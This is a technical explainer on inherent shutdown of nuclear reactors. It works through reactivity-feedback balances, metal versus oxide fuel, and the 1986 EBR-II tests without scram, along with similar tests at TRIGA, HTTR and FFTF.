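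Suppose that the inlet temperature stays the same and that power falls close to zero. The flow also becomes very small, but it does not stop, because warm sodium keeps rising out of the core and drawing cooler sodium in behind it. P/F therefore settles at a definite value. With P set to zero in the first term, the balance becomes

0 = −A + B(P/F − 1)

P/F = 1 + A/B = 1 + 0.045/0.255 ≈ 1.18

The core temperature rise therefore settles at no more than about 1.18 times normal. In EBR-II, the normal rise is 100 °C and the limit is about 118 °C, so the sodium leaves the core at most about 18 °C hotter than usual. If B accounted for 90 percent of the $0.30 instead of 85 percent, the ratio would be 1.11.

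In this calculation, the fuel gives back 4.5 cents of reactivity as it cools, and the sodium has to run hot enough to take away the same amount. The temperature at which the core settles depends on the ratio of A to B, not on the size of A + B, so a core with ten times as much feedback in the same proportions would settle at the same temperature.

The temperature can go much higher before it settles. If flow drops suddenly, power can't fall as quickly because delayed neutrons keep some fission going, so the ratio of power to flow (P/F) rises sharply. Marchaterre and colleagues estimated how high P/F could go before the coolant boiled in the Integral Fast Reactor, Argonne's proposed successor to EBR-II. Sodium would enter that core at about 330 °C, normally warm by 150 °C, and boil at around 930 °C, so the average coolant would reach its boiling point when P/F was about 4.

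Metal fuel has a stricter temperature limit than boiling, because it can combine with steel cladding to form an alloy that melts at a much lower temperature than the steel. For EBR-II's main fuel, Chang and colleagues put that temperature at 715 °C. In the proposed Argonne reactor, the average coolant temperature would reach 715 °C at a P/F of about 2.6, and the hottest pins would get there sooner. Damage builds up with time, so briefly exceeding the limit does not necessarily break the cladding. Surviving a loss of flow also depends on the pumps. Planchon and colleagues found that a longer coastdown, the gradual slowing of a pump after it loses power, lowers the peak temperature.

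### When a control rod comes out

In the third case the cooling works, but a control rod moves out of the core by mistake and adds $0.30. The pumps keep running and the inlet temperature has not had time to change, so

0 = (A + B)(P − 1) + 0.30

P = 1 + 0.30/0.30 = 2

Power doubles. The core temperature rise doubles with it, and the sodium leaves the core about 100 °C hotter than normal.

What happens next depends on the steam plant. If it goes on removing only the normal amount of heat, the surplus warms the sodium pool and the inlet temperature climbs. Power then falls back to normal, and the balance reduces to

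0 = C·δT + 0.30

with the inlet again about 42 °C above its usual temperature. Marchaterre and colleagues calculated the same pattern for their design, in which power rose at first and then settled at the rate at which the plant could remove heat. Feedback here limits the accident but does not shut the reactor down. Fission continues at normal power in a hotter plant until someone inserts the rods or the plant stops removing heat.

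The rod case shows the drawback of having so little feedback. A small A + B means that a modest rise in inlet temperature can stop the reactor, but it also means that a modest amount of added reactivity can cause a large jump in power. Keeping C at EBR-II's value and changing only A + B gives these results:

| A + B | Inlet rise that ends fission after a lost heat sink | Power after a rod adds $0.30 |
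|---|---|---|
| −$0.15 | 21 °C | 3 times normal |
| −$0.30 (EBR-II) | 42 °C | 2 times normal |
| −$0.60 | 83 °C | 1.5 times normal |
| −$1.20 | 167 °C | 1.25 times normal |

No value is best in both columns, so designers deal with the rod accident mainly by limiting how much reactivity a rod can add. A reactor needs excess reactivity at the start of a fuel cycle to offset what it loses as the fuel burns, and the control rods hold that excess down. Fast reactors can turn uranium-238 into plutonium almost as quickly as they use up their original fuel, so their reactivity changes little over the cycle. The rods then have less to hold down, and a withdrawn rod adds less. Marchaterre and colleagues considered this a further advantage of metal fuel, which breeds more plutonium inside the core than oxide does. Using more, weaker rods would also help but would cost more.

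Planchon and colleagues analyzed what could go wrong in EBR-II during a loss of flow without scram, and found that a single control rod could "easily overpower" the reactor's feedbacks and cause unacceptable temperatures.

### Why metal fuel does better when flow is lost

EBR-II used a uranium alloy, but most later fast reactors used oxide, the ceramic fuel common in water-cooled plants. According to *Fast Reactor Fuel Type and Reactor Safety Performance* (Wigeland and Cahalan, 2009), tests at EBR-II in the late 1960s showed that metal fuel could not stay in a reactor long enough to use much of its uranium. Changes to the fuel pins later solved the problem. One important feature is room for the fuel to swell, and about a quarter of the space inside a modern metal pin's cladding is initially free of fuel. By the 1980s designers could choose between metal and oxide, and interest in built-in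 shutdown gave them a new reason to consider metal.

The main difference is how well the two materials conduct heat. In a solid cylindrical pin that produces heat evenly, the temperature difference between center and surface is

ΔT = q / (4πk)

where q is the power per meter of pin and k is the thermal conductivity. The diameter cancels out. Marchaterre and colleagues give a k of 2.3 watts per meter per degree for oxide and 22 for metal. At 40 kilowatts per meter, the center of an oxide pin would be about 1,380 °C hotter than its surface, compared with about 145 °C for metal. Metal pins also contain liquid sodium between the fuel and the cladding, where oxide pins contain gas, and this keeps the surface of the fuel cooler too.

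Wigeland and Cahalan list typical values for fresh fuel, here converted to Celsius:

| | Oxide fuel | Metal fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity (watts per meter per degree) | 2.1–4.3 | 18–28 |
| Peak temperature at 40 kilowatts per meter | 2,090 °C | 790 °C |
| Melting point of the fuel | 2,730 °C | 1,080 °C |
| Temperature at which cladding in contact with the fuel starts to melt | 1,400 °C | 730 °C |

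The sodium in such a reactor leaves the core at 500 to 550 °C. If power falls to near zero, the center of an oxide pin cools by more than 1,500 °C toward the sodium's temperature, and the center of a metal pin by only about 260 °C. As the fuel cools, the Doppler effect and fuel expansion reverse and restore reactivity. An oxide core regains more because its fuel cools further. It also tends to have a stronger Doppler effect, since oxygen in the fuel slows some neutrons to energies where the resonances matter.

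In the balance, this appears as a larger A. The core temperature rise after a loss of flow settles at 1 + A/B times normal. If A equaled B, the rise would settle at twice normal, and if A were three times B, it would settle at four times normal, the point at which sodium would boil in Argonne's proposed reactor. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show how fuel that responds strongly to its own temperature can make a loss of flow worse. Oxide cores also fare worse when a heat sink is lost, because a larger A + B requires a greater rise in inlet temperature.

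Oxide fuel has the advantage when a rod comes out, at least at first, because its larger A + B limits the initial jump in power. Wigeland and Cahalan point out that this advantage may not last. A large rise in power soon exceeds what the plant can remove, and the reactor then has the same problem as when it loses its heat sink.

Metal and oxide fuel have similar relative margins to melting, since both reach about 80 percent of their melting temperature, on the absolute scale, at the center of the pin. Metal fuel also forms a low-melting alloy with the cladding, which is an additional problem. Its advantage in a loss of coolant flow is that it adds back little reactivity as it cools.

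The choice of fuel also matters less if the trip system works. The control rods have a much larger effect than the differences in feedback, so the main remaining difference is the extra heat stored in oxide fuel. Wigeland and Cahalan believe that designers can make either fuel acceptable even without a scram. An oxide core needs more design changes, such as using more and thinner pins that each produce less power per meter. According to the conduction formula, halving the power per meter halves the temperature difference inside the pin, and with it much of the reactivity that the fuel can add as it cools. However, the core then needs more pins or must produce less power.

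Wigeland and Cahalan found a more fundamental difference between oxide and metal fuel in accidents so severe that feedback cannot keep power and cooling in balance and the fuel melts. Molten oxide tends to freeze when it reaches cooler parts of the assembly, and the blockages can trap the rest of the fuel in the core, where it may gather into a shape that restarts the chain reaction violently. Molten metal fuel mixes with the cladding, stays liquid at lower temperatures and can flow up and out of the core, which removes the material that sustains fission. Experiments supported this for rod withdrawals and lost heat sinks, but they had only simulations for a loss of flow.

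Planchon and colleagues expected metal-fueled reactors of any size to share EBR-II's favorable pattern, with a small A + B made up mostly of B. High conductivity keeps the fuel cool in large cores as well as small ones. But B also includes the effect of sodium density, which can turn positive in a large core and cancel some of the benefit. A metal-fueled power reactor therefore needs its own measurements of A, B and C before anyone can apply EBR-II's results to it.

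## What did the EBR-II tests of 1986 show?

On April 3, 1986, Argonne cut the electricity to EBR-II's coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power, and no control rod moved. The core got hotter for about a minute and a half, then temperature feedback brought the power down. Later that day, operators returned the reactor to full power and stopped the flow of heat to the steam plant, and the reactor shut itself down again.

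These tests came near the end of a two-year program of almost 60 tests. How much they prove depends on how the engineers had prepared the plant and which protection systems they had left on.

### The plant and its instruments

EBR-II's tank held about 340 cubic meters of sodium at 371 °C. Two main pumps pushed sodium from this pool up through the core, and the hot sodium then passed through a heat exchanger and back into the pool. A separate secondary loop carried the heat from the exchanger to the steam generators. The core was small even for a research plant. Its fuel pins were 3.3 millimeters thick, and the fueled part of each was only 34 centimeters tall.

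Each main pump in EBR-II had its own motor-generator set, in which a motor running on outside power turned a generator through a clutch, and the generator powered the pump. If the outside power failed, the energy in the heavy spinning parts could keep the pump turning for a while. The reactor's outlet pipe also had a small auxiliary pump with a backup battery, which provided about 5 percent of normal flow, according to Planchon, Singer and colleagues (1985) in *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests*.

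Argonne had built a fuel assembly called XX09, with two flowmeters and thermocouples at several heights, to measure conditions inside the core. It sat in the fifth row of assemblies, among the ordinary fuel. During tests, a computer logged about 300 readings from around the plant every half second.

### Working up to full power

The program began in June 1984 with tests that included a scram. In test 17, the most severe, operators cut the power to every sodium pump, including the auxiliary one, and dropped the rods at the same moment. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) reports that fission power fell from 53.9 to 8.2 megawatts within one second. The main pumps stopped in less than a minute, and natural circulation carried away the decay heat. Argonne therefore already knew that the sodium could cool a shut-down core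 without pumps, but still had to find out whether the core would shut down if the rods did not drop.

The team then ran nineteen loss-of-flow tests without a scram, numbered 27 to 45. The first six took place in May 1985 at 16.7 percent power. The team had also reduced the flow to 19 percent, so the ratio of power to flow was 0.88 and the sodium warmed almost as much on its way through the core as it did at full power. The team raised the power in stages over the remaining tests, which ended in April 1986. After each test, it compared the measurements with the predictions and made sure it understood any differences before going on.

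Planchon and colleagues list the conditions of all 19 tests, along with the highest cladding temperature that they predicted for each, including an allowance for uncertainty. This selection shows how the program progressed:

| Test | Starting power | Time for main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 16.7% | 85 seconds | On | 613 °C |
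| 30 | 16.7% | 85 seconds | Off | 677 °C |
| 37 | 100% | 600 seconds | Off | 604 °C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 seconds | Off | 672 °C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 seconds | Battery | 713 °C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 seconds | Battery | 774 °C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 seconds | Battery | 802 °C |

Tests 37 and 39 represented a future plant whose heavier pumps would take longer to stop. Electronic controls slowed EBR-II's pumps to match, and the auxiliary pump was off, so natural circulation alone eventually cooled the core. Tests 43 to 45 simulated a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power but still has its batteries.

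The blackout tests required changes to the plant. In 1985, a typical loss of power stopped EBR-II's pumps in about a minute. *Effect of primary pump coastdown on unprotected loss-of-flow transients in EBR-II*, a conference paper from before the tests, says one aim was to check the predicted maximum power at which the reactor could survive a blackout with a failed trip system. Argonne then upgraded the pump controls so that the motor-generator sets stayed connected to the pumps as they slowed, which extended the coastdown to about 95 seconds. Neither the old controllers nor an operator by hand could have done this.

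Even with the longer coastdown, the predicted temperatures for tests 44 and 45 exceeded 715 °C, Argonne's usual limit for events expected during the plant's life. Because damage to the cladding builds up over time, engineers heated samples of fuel in a furnace to measure how long they lasted, and used the results to set a time limit for each temperature. They then ran a special assembly in EBR-II at a constant high temperature until a pin failed. The cladding broke in the gas space above the fuel and released some fission gas, without further harm. The pin had lasted longer than the new limit, so Argonne allowed the two tests, expecting no fuel failures.

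### Which protection was off?

Idaho National Laboratory's short popular account, *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration*, says that operators "deliberately took the EBR-II shutdown systems out of service". Some technical reports use similar language. Sumner and Wei's summary describes the plant's protection system as disabled, but their detailed description of the test and the one by Planchon and colleagues both show that the reactor could still scram.

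For the loss-of-flow tests, the team bypassed the trips that normally responded to low flow or to hot sodium leaving the fuel assemblies, because they would have dropped the rods as soon as the pumps slowed down. In their place, a key switch armed a special trip, based on temperatures in XX09, that would have dropped the rods if the core had become hotter than planned. This trip needed two of four channels to agree, and it met Argonne's standards for safety equipment.

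During the blackout tests, a computer also compared the speed of the pumps with the planned coastdown and could drop a control rod if they slowed too quickly. This safeguard did not meet the standard for safety equipment. It was meant to limit damage to the fuel after a likely pump fault, so that the team could repeat the test.

The engineers cut the power to the motors that normally move the control rods in and out, so that a rod could not move out by mistake and overpower the feedbacks. This did not affect the scram, which used a separate mechanism. The usual trips for such an accident would not have been effective if it began at low power and low flow. The XX09 trip could have protected the reactor, but the team preferred to rule the accident out.

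The heat-sink test needed even less intervention. The normal trips on power, flow and outlet temperature stayed in service. The test ran "without scram" because power and core temperatures fell from the start and nothing set off a trip.

None of the armed trips acted, so they do not undermine the main result, but they show where Argonne's confidence ended. Its analysts had calculated that if the pumps stopped much faster than planned, feedback would keep temperatures within limits at low power, but the reactor would need the XX09 trip in the higher-power tests. The only likely cause they found for both pumps slowing rapidly at once was a loss of power to the site, the accident that the blackout tests were meant to imitate. The result therefore depended on the longer coastdown.

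In its account, Idaho National Laboratory also says the tests simulated the failures behind the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That is misleading, because neither accident was a loss of flow without a scram. At Three Mile Island, the reactor scrammed, coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and decay heat later melted the core. The Chernobyl accident, three weeks after the EBR-II tests, began with a surge in power.

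### The pumps stop

Planchon and colleagues give the starting power of test 45 as 100 percent in their table and 95 percent in their discussion of the results. Sumner and Wei resolve the discrepancy with a heat balance that operators calculated just before the test. It gave 60.0 megawatts, or 96 percent of EBR-II's design power of 62.5 megawatts. Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, call 60 megawatts full power, which probably explains the 100 percent figure.

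The test began when operators opened the breaker that supplied the motor-generator sets. This cut the power to the main pumps and to the pump in the secondary loop. Sumner and Wei list the speed of the main pumps, in revolutions per minute:

| Seconds after the power cut | Pump 1 | Pump 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 792 | 762 |
| 3 | 606 | 576 |
| 7 | 398 | 374 |
| 17 | 214 | 199 |
| 36.5 | 105 | 100 |
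| 64.5 | 46 | 42 |
| 90 | 17 | 1 |
| 98.5 | Stopped | Stopped |

The pumps took 95 seconds to coast down, but they lost half their speed in the first seven. Flow through this kind of pump falls roughly in proportion to its speed, so the feedbacks had only seconds to start lowering the power.

The new controls made their difference later, because they drew less energy from the spinning motor at the beginning and saved it for the end. In test 17, pump 1 had slowed to 56 revolutions per minute after 33 seconds and had stopped by 42 seconds. In test 45, it was still turning at 105 revolutions per minute after 36 seconds. The clutch had to keep its own power supply to do this. Heat alone reduced the fission, but a controller and a powered clutch gave it time to do so by keeping the pump turning longer.

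Chang and colleagues report that the core temperature rose substantially, peaked at about 90 seconds, and then fell far below the peak as fission declined. The sodium entered the core at about 344 °C. According to Briggs, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses*, its temperature there changed by only about 3 °C over 15 minutes, rising in one part of the inlet and dropping in the other. This change contributed little to the shutdown, which came from the extra heat the sodium picked up inside the core, as the reactivity balance predicts for a loss of flow.

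The measured peak sodium temperature near the top of XX09 agreed well with Argonne's central prediction. The 802 °C in the earlier table is a calculation for the hottest cladding in the hottest fuel assembly, with unfavorable assumptions about the pumps, the feedbacks and the assembly itself. No thermocouple measured that pin, so the case that it stayed within its limit depends on the same computer models that correctly predicted the temperatures in XX09. Planchon and colleagues concluded that the peaks in all the loss-of-flow tests were well below any safety limit set by the fuel or by boiling sodium, and they reported no damage to the core or the plant.

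Power was still around 5 percent in the second half of the 15-minute record, according to *Simulations of the EBR-II Tests SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R* by Sumner and Moisseytsev. Decay heat would have supplied roughly 2 percent by then, so some fission was probably still going on, as one would expect with the auxiliary pump running. By the balance in the previous section, 5 percent power corresponds to a flow of a little over 4 percent, which is close to what that pump could deliver. Power had fallen to match the flow and stayed there, and the sodium leaving the core was returning to about its normal temperature.

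Test 45 only partly tested natural circulation, because the auxiliary pump was on. After the main pumps stopped, the flow was about two and a half times that in test 17, in which the auxiliary pump was off and the scram had left less heat to drive the circulation. Test 39 did reach natural circulation from full power without a scram, but its main pumps took 300 seconds to stop. None of the 19 tests combined full power, a 95-second coastdown and no auxiliary pump.

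The records also contain a small discrepancy. Sumner and Wei write that no automatic or operator action took place until the reactor was scrammed at the end. Yet their own data show the auxiliary pump's current rising from about 6,000 amperes to 9,400 between the tenth and twelfth minutes, and Briggs and colleagues attribute a jump in sodium flow to this increase. The plant therefore did not run untouched for the whole 15 minutes, but the change came long after the temperature peak, so it could not have affected the main result.

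### The heat sink disappears

In the second test, operators left the main pumps running but cut power to the secondary loop's pump. They then reversed the voltage so that the pump opposed the sodium's natural circulation, and flow in the loop had essentially stopped after about three minutes. The operators also blocked the automatic opening of the shutdown coolers, which can release heat from the pool directly to the outside air.

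Many faults can stop a steam plant from taking heat, including failed feedwater pumps, stuck valves and broken controllers. Planchon and colleagues reasoned that stopping the secondary flow would be at least as severe as any of these faults, so one test could cover them all. They first ran the same kind of test from half power, but they predicted such a slow and mild response that they saw no need for a long build-up or new equipment.

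The pool warmed, and the hotter sodium entering the core reduced the power. Planchon and colleagues report that fission had almost ended by the time the inlet temperature had risen by 42 °C, while Chang and colleagues report that it was approaching zero at a rise of about 45 °C. The 42 °C figure matches the reactivity balance. The core outlet temperature fell throughout.

The size of the pool explains why this was so much gentler than losing the pumps. With standard values for the density and heat capacity of sodium, warming 340 cubic meters by 42 °C takes about 16 gigajoules. EBR-II would need nearly four and a half minutes at 60 megawatts to produce that much heat. The power dropped as the pool warmed, so the approach to shutdown took longer than that. In the loss-of-flow test, by contrast, only the small amount of sodium in and around the core could absorb the excess heat during the first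 few seconds.

The test showed that with the secondary loop stopped and the shutdown coolers blocked, fission in the core would stop on its own and the pool could absorb the decay heat temporarily. The pool could not do this forever, so in a longer accident the plant would have needed those coolers or another way to carry heat outside.

### Feedback first, scram second?

Planchon and colleagues concluded that a sodium-cooled reactor could be "inherently safe for severe undercooling accidents". This conclusion covers only accidents in which the core produces more heat than the coolant removes. They are less careful in the paper's introduction, where they say the tests show that such reactors can be "extraordinarily and inherently safe".

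The tests also answered an older objection that nobody could prove built-in safety by experiment without risking the reactor. EBR-II survived the full-power tests, and small disturbances of flow and inlet temperature, which any operator could repeat, had correctly indicated how it would behave in them. A new plant could use the same method to check its own feedbacks before relying on them.

The paper then went further, suggesting that designers could make feedback the preferred protection against expected equipment failures and keep the scram as a "much simplified" backup. Chang and colleagues also proposed feedback as the first line of defense and the trip system as the second. They thought this would let designers remove many redundant trips and make the system cheaper.

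The reasoning behind the proposal goes back to the 1985 paper, in which Planchon and colleagues accepted that redundant and diverse trip systems can be highly reliable. But each gain in reliability adds equipment and makes the plant harder to build, operate and maintain. A passive feature avoids much of that complexity. Its reliability depends instead on the quality of the design and manufacturing and on the test data behind it, because a core with the wrong feedback has no redundant channel to correct the error.

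A reactor that relied on feedback as its first protection still needed a way to limit the harm from a control rod withdrawn by mistake. Chang and colleagues wanted operators to control the reactor's power without the rods, by changing the flow of sodium and the demand for steam. The rods would then need to hold much less reactivity, so such an accident would do less harm. The group planned tests in which EBR-II would move between 40 and 100 percent power with its rod motors off. Later tests raised and lowered the power by changing the flow of secondary sodium and feedwater.

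This scheme had its own weakness, because a secondary pump running too fast would return colder sodium to the core, and the same feedback that shuts down an overheated reactor would then raise the power. Chang and colleagues found this to be the worst of the controller failures they examined. If it began at low power and flow and the trip on outlet temperature also failed, it could overheat the reactor. They considered this combination very unlikely and slow enough for operators to intervene, but their defense against it still included a trip.

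### What one small reactor can prove

The tests showed that a complete power plant, with real pumps, fuel and pipes, can lose its coolant flow or its heat sink at full power and reduce its own fission before anything breaks. They showed this more convincingly than any computer simulation could have.

The tests provide less evidence about how often feedback would work. If 19 trials of some device all succeed, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Analysts estimate that the trip systems discussed earlier fail in perhaps one to 22 of every million demands. This comparison is somewhat unfair to feedback, because hot steel always expands and doesn't stick at random as a mechanical part might. But the starting state of the core, the way its assemblies touch and bend, or the coastdown of the pumps could differ from one occasion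 to the next. The case for reliability has to come from understanding those conditions, because no one can run enough full-scale tests to measure the failure rate.

EBR-II was also in good condition for the experiment. Just before the final tests, the team measured the reactivity feedbacks of that core loading and ran the pumps down to check their behavior, whereas an accident would come without such preparation.

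EBR-II's small size also limits what the tests showed. In a large core, unlike EBR-II's, expanding sodium can add reactivity. Planchon and colleagues had calculations to support their view that large metal-fueled reactors would behave similarly, but EBR-II could not test those calculations. The tests also did not cover the withdrawal of a control rod, which Chang and colleagues listed as work still to be done.

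### Could other models reproduce the tests?

Designers depend on computer models to apply the results to a new reactor. Argonne's predictions in 1986 were good, but its models drew on more than a decade of tests on the same plant. In 2012 the IAEA began a fairer trial, a comparison that eventually included 19 organizations from 11 countries. Argonne gave them the dimensions of the plant and the conditions for tests 17 and 45, but withheld the results until they had submitted their first calculations.

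Eight groups simulated test 45 in this blind round. Half predicted the flow through pump 2 to within 10 percent throughout the test. All eight predicted the right shape for the temperature curve at the start of the reactor's outlet pipe, but they disagreed widely about its peak, and most predicted too high a temperature afterwards. An instrument fault spoiled the measurements of this temperature from about 75 to 200 seconds. Several groups improved their results after seeing the data, but the revised models still predicted hotter sodium entering the heat exchanger than the thermocouple there had measured.

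Briggs and colleagues suspected that the models had mixed the sodium too thoroughly. In the real plant, warm sodium may have settled above cooler sodium, and some may have leaked from the outlet region into the pool. The thermocouple at the heat exchanger may also have sat in a cool part of the stream. Some groups had mistakenly treated the two main pumps as one. The pumps were nominally identical but had different piping, and they behaved differently.

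These errors concern sodium outside the core, and overestimating its temperature is usually safer than underestimating it. Predictions of the central result were more accurate. Sumner and Moisseytsev's new model of the plant, built from the same specifications as everyone else's, predicted the power in test 45 reasonably well, especially in the first half. Its prediction of the flow through the less important of the core's two inlet routes was off by about 40 percent, possibly because the flowmeter was unreliable at such low flows.

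Argonne National Laboratory later extended the work to other tests, including test 39 and two loss-of-heat-sink tests. The laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program* found good overall agreement between calculated and measured power, flow and temperature, and attributed the remaining differences to simplified models, uncertain component behavior and the instruments.

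## Which other reactors have shut down without a trip signal?

Operators of reactors other than EBR-II have also held the control rods still and waited for fission to die down. Some of these tests relied on temperature feedback alone, as at EBR-II, and others also used a passive device. The control rods did go in during the Chinese tests of 2023, though many people cite those tests as proof that a reactor can shut itself down.

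### TRIGA and its pulses

TRIGA, a research reactor that sits in a pool of water, has the fastest feedback. The American company General Atomics designed it, and 24 countries have installed a total of 66. TRIGA fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel itself. Hydrogen atoms vibrate more strongly as they warm up, and a slow neutron that hits one can gain energy instead of losing it. Faster neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235. Reactivity therefore drops as soon as the fuel heats up, whereas in most water-cooled reactors the heat must first pass through the cladding to reach the moderator.

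Operators use this property to produce short bursts of neutrons for experiments. They drive a control rod out of the core, which adds more than a dollar of reactivity, and power shoots up on prompt neutrons alone. A simple model shows how the pulse ends. Suppose that the rod adds ρ₀ dollars, that each degree of warming removes α dollars, and that all the heat stays in the fuel. Power peaks when the warming has brought reactivity back down to one dollar:

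ΔT at the peak = (ρ₀ − 1) / α

The fuel releases about as much heat while power falls as it did while power rose, so

ΔT at the end = 2(ρ₀ − 1) / α

If the rod adds $2 of reactivity and each degree of warming removes one cent, power peaks once the fuel has warmed by 100 °C, and the pulse ends once it has warmed by 200 °C. By then the heat has removed the $2 the rod added, so the core is critical again but not shut down. As the fuel cools, power would settle at whatever level kept it warm, so the operators still need control rods to end fission.

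Some TRIGA cores reach 250 megawatts in a pulse that lasts about 40 milliseconds, and the most powerful pulses reach 22,000 megawatts. Even if power stayed at 250 megawatts for the full 40 milliseconds, the pulse would release only 10 megajoules, or less than 3 kilowatt-hours. No falling rod could stop a power surge that quickly, but stopping it this fast depends on a fuel that power reactors do not use.

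### Pulling rods out at HTTR

The EBR-II program did not test withdrawing a control rod, which its engineers considered the hardest accident for feedback to handle. Japan has tested a mild version of this accident in the High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), which the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) runs at Oarai. HTTR produces up to 30 megawatts of heat and uses graphite to slow neutrons and helium to carry heat away. Its fuel consists of particles about a millimeter wide, each with a uranium dioxide center and four layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the fission products.

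*Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the rod tests, which JAEA carried out between 2002 and 2006. Operators switched off the automatic power control and cut the electricity to the drives of 15 of the 16 pairs of rods. They then raised the central pair by 20, 30 or 40 millimeters, at 1 or 5 millimeters a second. The first tests started from 30 percent of full power, and later ones from up to 80 percent.

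At 80 percent, power rose each time, peaked, and settled somewhat above its starting level. The final power depended on how far the rods had moved but not on how fast. The peak depended on both, because graphite takes time to warm up and a quick withdrawal lets power climb further before feedback limits it.

Feedback limited the accident but did not shut the reactor down, as the reactivity balance predicts for a withdrawn rod. The rods moved by at most 4 centimeters in a core 2.9 meters tall, so the tests provide little evidence about what would happen if a rod came out completely.

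### HTTR without helium flow

In March 2024, JAEA stopped all three of HTTR's helium circulators at full power and left the control rods where they were. Helium flow dropped to zero almost at once. Nagasumi and colleagues report that power fell below 1 percent in about 13 minutes.

HTTR's core had much more time to respond than EBR-II's because it produces only 2.5 megawatts per cubic meter and is mostly graphite, which can absorb a lot of heat. Based on standard values for graphite, 30 megawatts would warm the core by roughly 1 °C a second if no heat escaped. In EBR-II, the sodium in the core could overheat within seconds of losing its flow.

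After about 14 hours near zero fission power, HTTR's chain reaction restarted because the core had cooled and lost some of its xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Power climbed to about 2.5 percent and settled at about 1.2 percent, or 0.36 megawatts. Operators ended the test with a manual scram at 16.5 hours.

HTTR's heat escaped through the wall of the reactor vessel. Water-cooled panels surround the vessel without touching it, and heat crosses the gap by radiation and natural air movement. With the vessel's surface at 300 to 350 °C and the panels at 20 to 40 °C, the panels could remove about 0.7 megawatts, enough to carry away all the heat from the core. Fission produced 0.36 megawatts, and decay heat would have added perhaps 0.2 if the reactor had run long enough beforehand to build up a normal stock of fission products. The vessel cooled from the start and never approached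 its limit of 440 °C.

No instrument measured the peak temperature of the fuel. JAEA's calculations before the test predicted that it would rise by a few tens of degrees at most and stay below 1,495 °C, the limit for normal operation. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the fuel stayed under its design limit of 1,600 °C and, according to later analysis, settled at around 800 °C. The pre-test calculations had also predicted the restart but put the final power below 1 percent, slightly less than the operators saw.

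As at EBR-II, the engineers disabled selected trips and kept the scram. A mode switch locked the rods against normal movement, raised the helium temperature that would trigger a trip, and delayed the low-flow trips for 17 hours. If the operators had done nothing, those trips would then have dropped the rods. JAEA chose 17 hours because it calculated that the fuel would stay below 1,495 °C for that long. It expected the core to warm slowly after that, but not past 1,600 °C.

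The official accounts give dates for the test that differ by a day. Nagasumi and colleagues give March 28 to 29, while JAEA's *Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR* (2024) gives March 27 to 28. The announcement is dated March 28 and describes the test as finished, so the earlier dates must be correct.

This was the last of three such tests. OECD NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, from the Nuclear Energy Agency that helped to organize them, gives the sequence:

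| Date | Starting power | Helium circulators | Cooling panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 9 megawatts | Stopped | On |
| January 2022 | 9 megawatts | Stopped | Off |
| March 2024 | 30 megawatts | Stopped | On |

No test combined full power with the loss of the panels. The panels need pumps to circulate their water, so the 2024 test stopped forced cooling of the core but not of the whole plant.

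HTTR's small size also helped. The 0.7 megawatts that left through the vessel was 2.3 percent of full power, well above the decay heat a day after shutdown. Doubling every dimension of the reactor would give the vessel four times the surface area but the core eight times the volume. At the same power density and vessel temperature, this would halve the share of full power that could escape. Designers who rely on heat loss through the vessel therefore have to limit the power and width of each core, and often build several small reactors instead of one large one.

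### Rapsodie, FFTF and the trouble with oxide

Oxide fuel makes it harder for a sodium-cooled reactor to survive a loss of flow, because the fuel runs very hot and adds a lot of reactivity as it cools. In 1983, French engineers stopped the coolant flow without a scram at Rapsodie, a small fast reactor. Lucoff (1987), in *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility*, calls this the first attempt to show that feedback and natural circulation could keep a sodium-cooled oxide core intact.

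Lucoff worked at the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), an oxide-fueled reactor at Hanford in Washington state. It was designed to produce 400 megawatts of heat, more than six times as much as EBR-II, and released all of it to the air instead of making electricity. Its staff started their own passive safety program in about 1985 and began testing the reactor in 1986.

They first measured the feedbacks much as Argonne had at EBR-II, in almost 200 steps that changed the power, flow and inlet temperature. Changing power and flow together, for example, kept the sodium temperatures steady while the fuel temperature changed, which isolated the effects behind A.

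In June 1986 they also cut the flow from 96 to 87 percent without moving the rods. Once the inlet temperature had returned to its original value, power had dropped from 75 to 71 percent. At EBR-II, by comparison, a cut in flow reduced power by nearly the same proportion. With an unchanged inlet temperature, the balance for the FFTF test becomes

0 = A(0.71 − 0.75) + B(0.71/0.87 − 0.75/0.96)

which makes A/B about 0.9. The reported figures are whole percentages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8, but even the bottom of that range is above EBR-II's 0.18. With a ratio of 0.9, the core temperature rise after a loss of flow from full power would settle at about 1.9 times normal, compared with 1.18 times at EBR-II. This is the penalty that theory predicts for oxide fuel.

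### Pipes of gas around the core

According to Lucoff (1989), FFTF's engineers developed a passive device called a gas expansion module to offset the reactivity that oxide fuel adds as it cools during a loss of flow.

The module is a steel pipe about 4 inches wide, standing upright at the edge of the core. It is sealed at the top, open at the bottom and partly filled with argon. When the main pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the pipe and squeezes the argon above the level of the fuel. The sodium beside the fuel scatters some escaping neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the pressure drops, the argon expands and the sodium sinks below the fuel. Neutrons that the sodium would have scattered back now escape through the gas.

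The module fits Category B in the IAEA's scheme because it works without anything detecting the loss of flow or any solid part moving.

The team installed nine modules and measured their effect with the reactor slightly below critical. Stopping the pumps lowered reactivity by $1.31, or 14.5 cents per module. A computer calculation had predicted 19.2 cents per module, about a third more. The modules appeared to work better at higher power, with a total effect of about $1.60 in the tests from half power. For comparison, EBR-II's entire feedback between zero and full power was $0.30.

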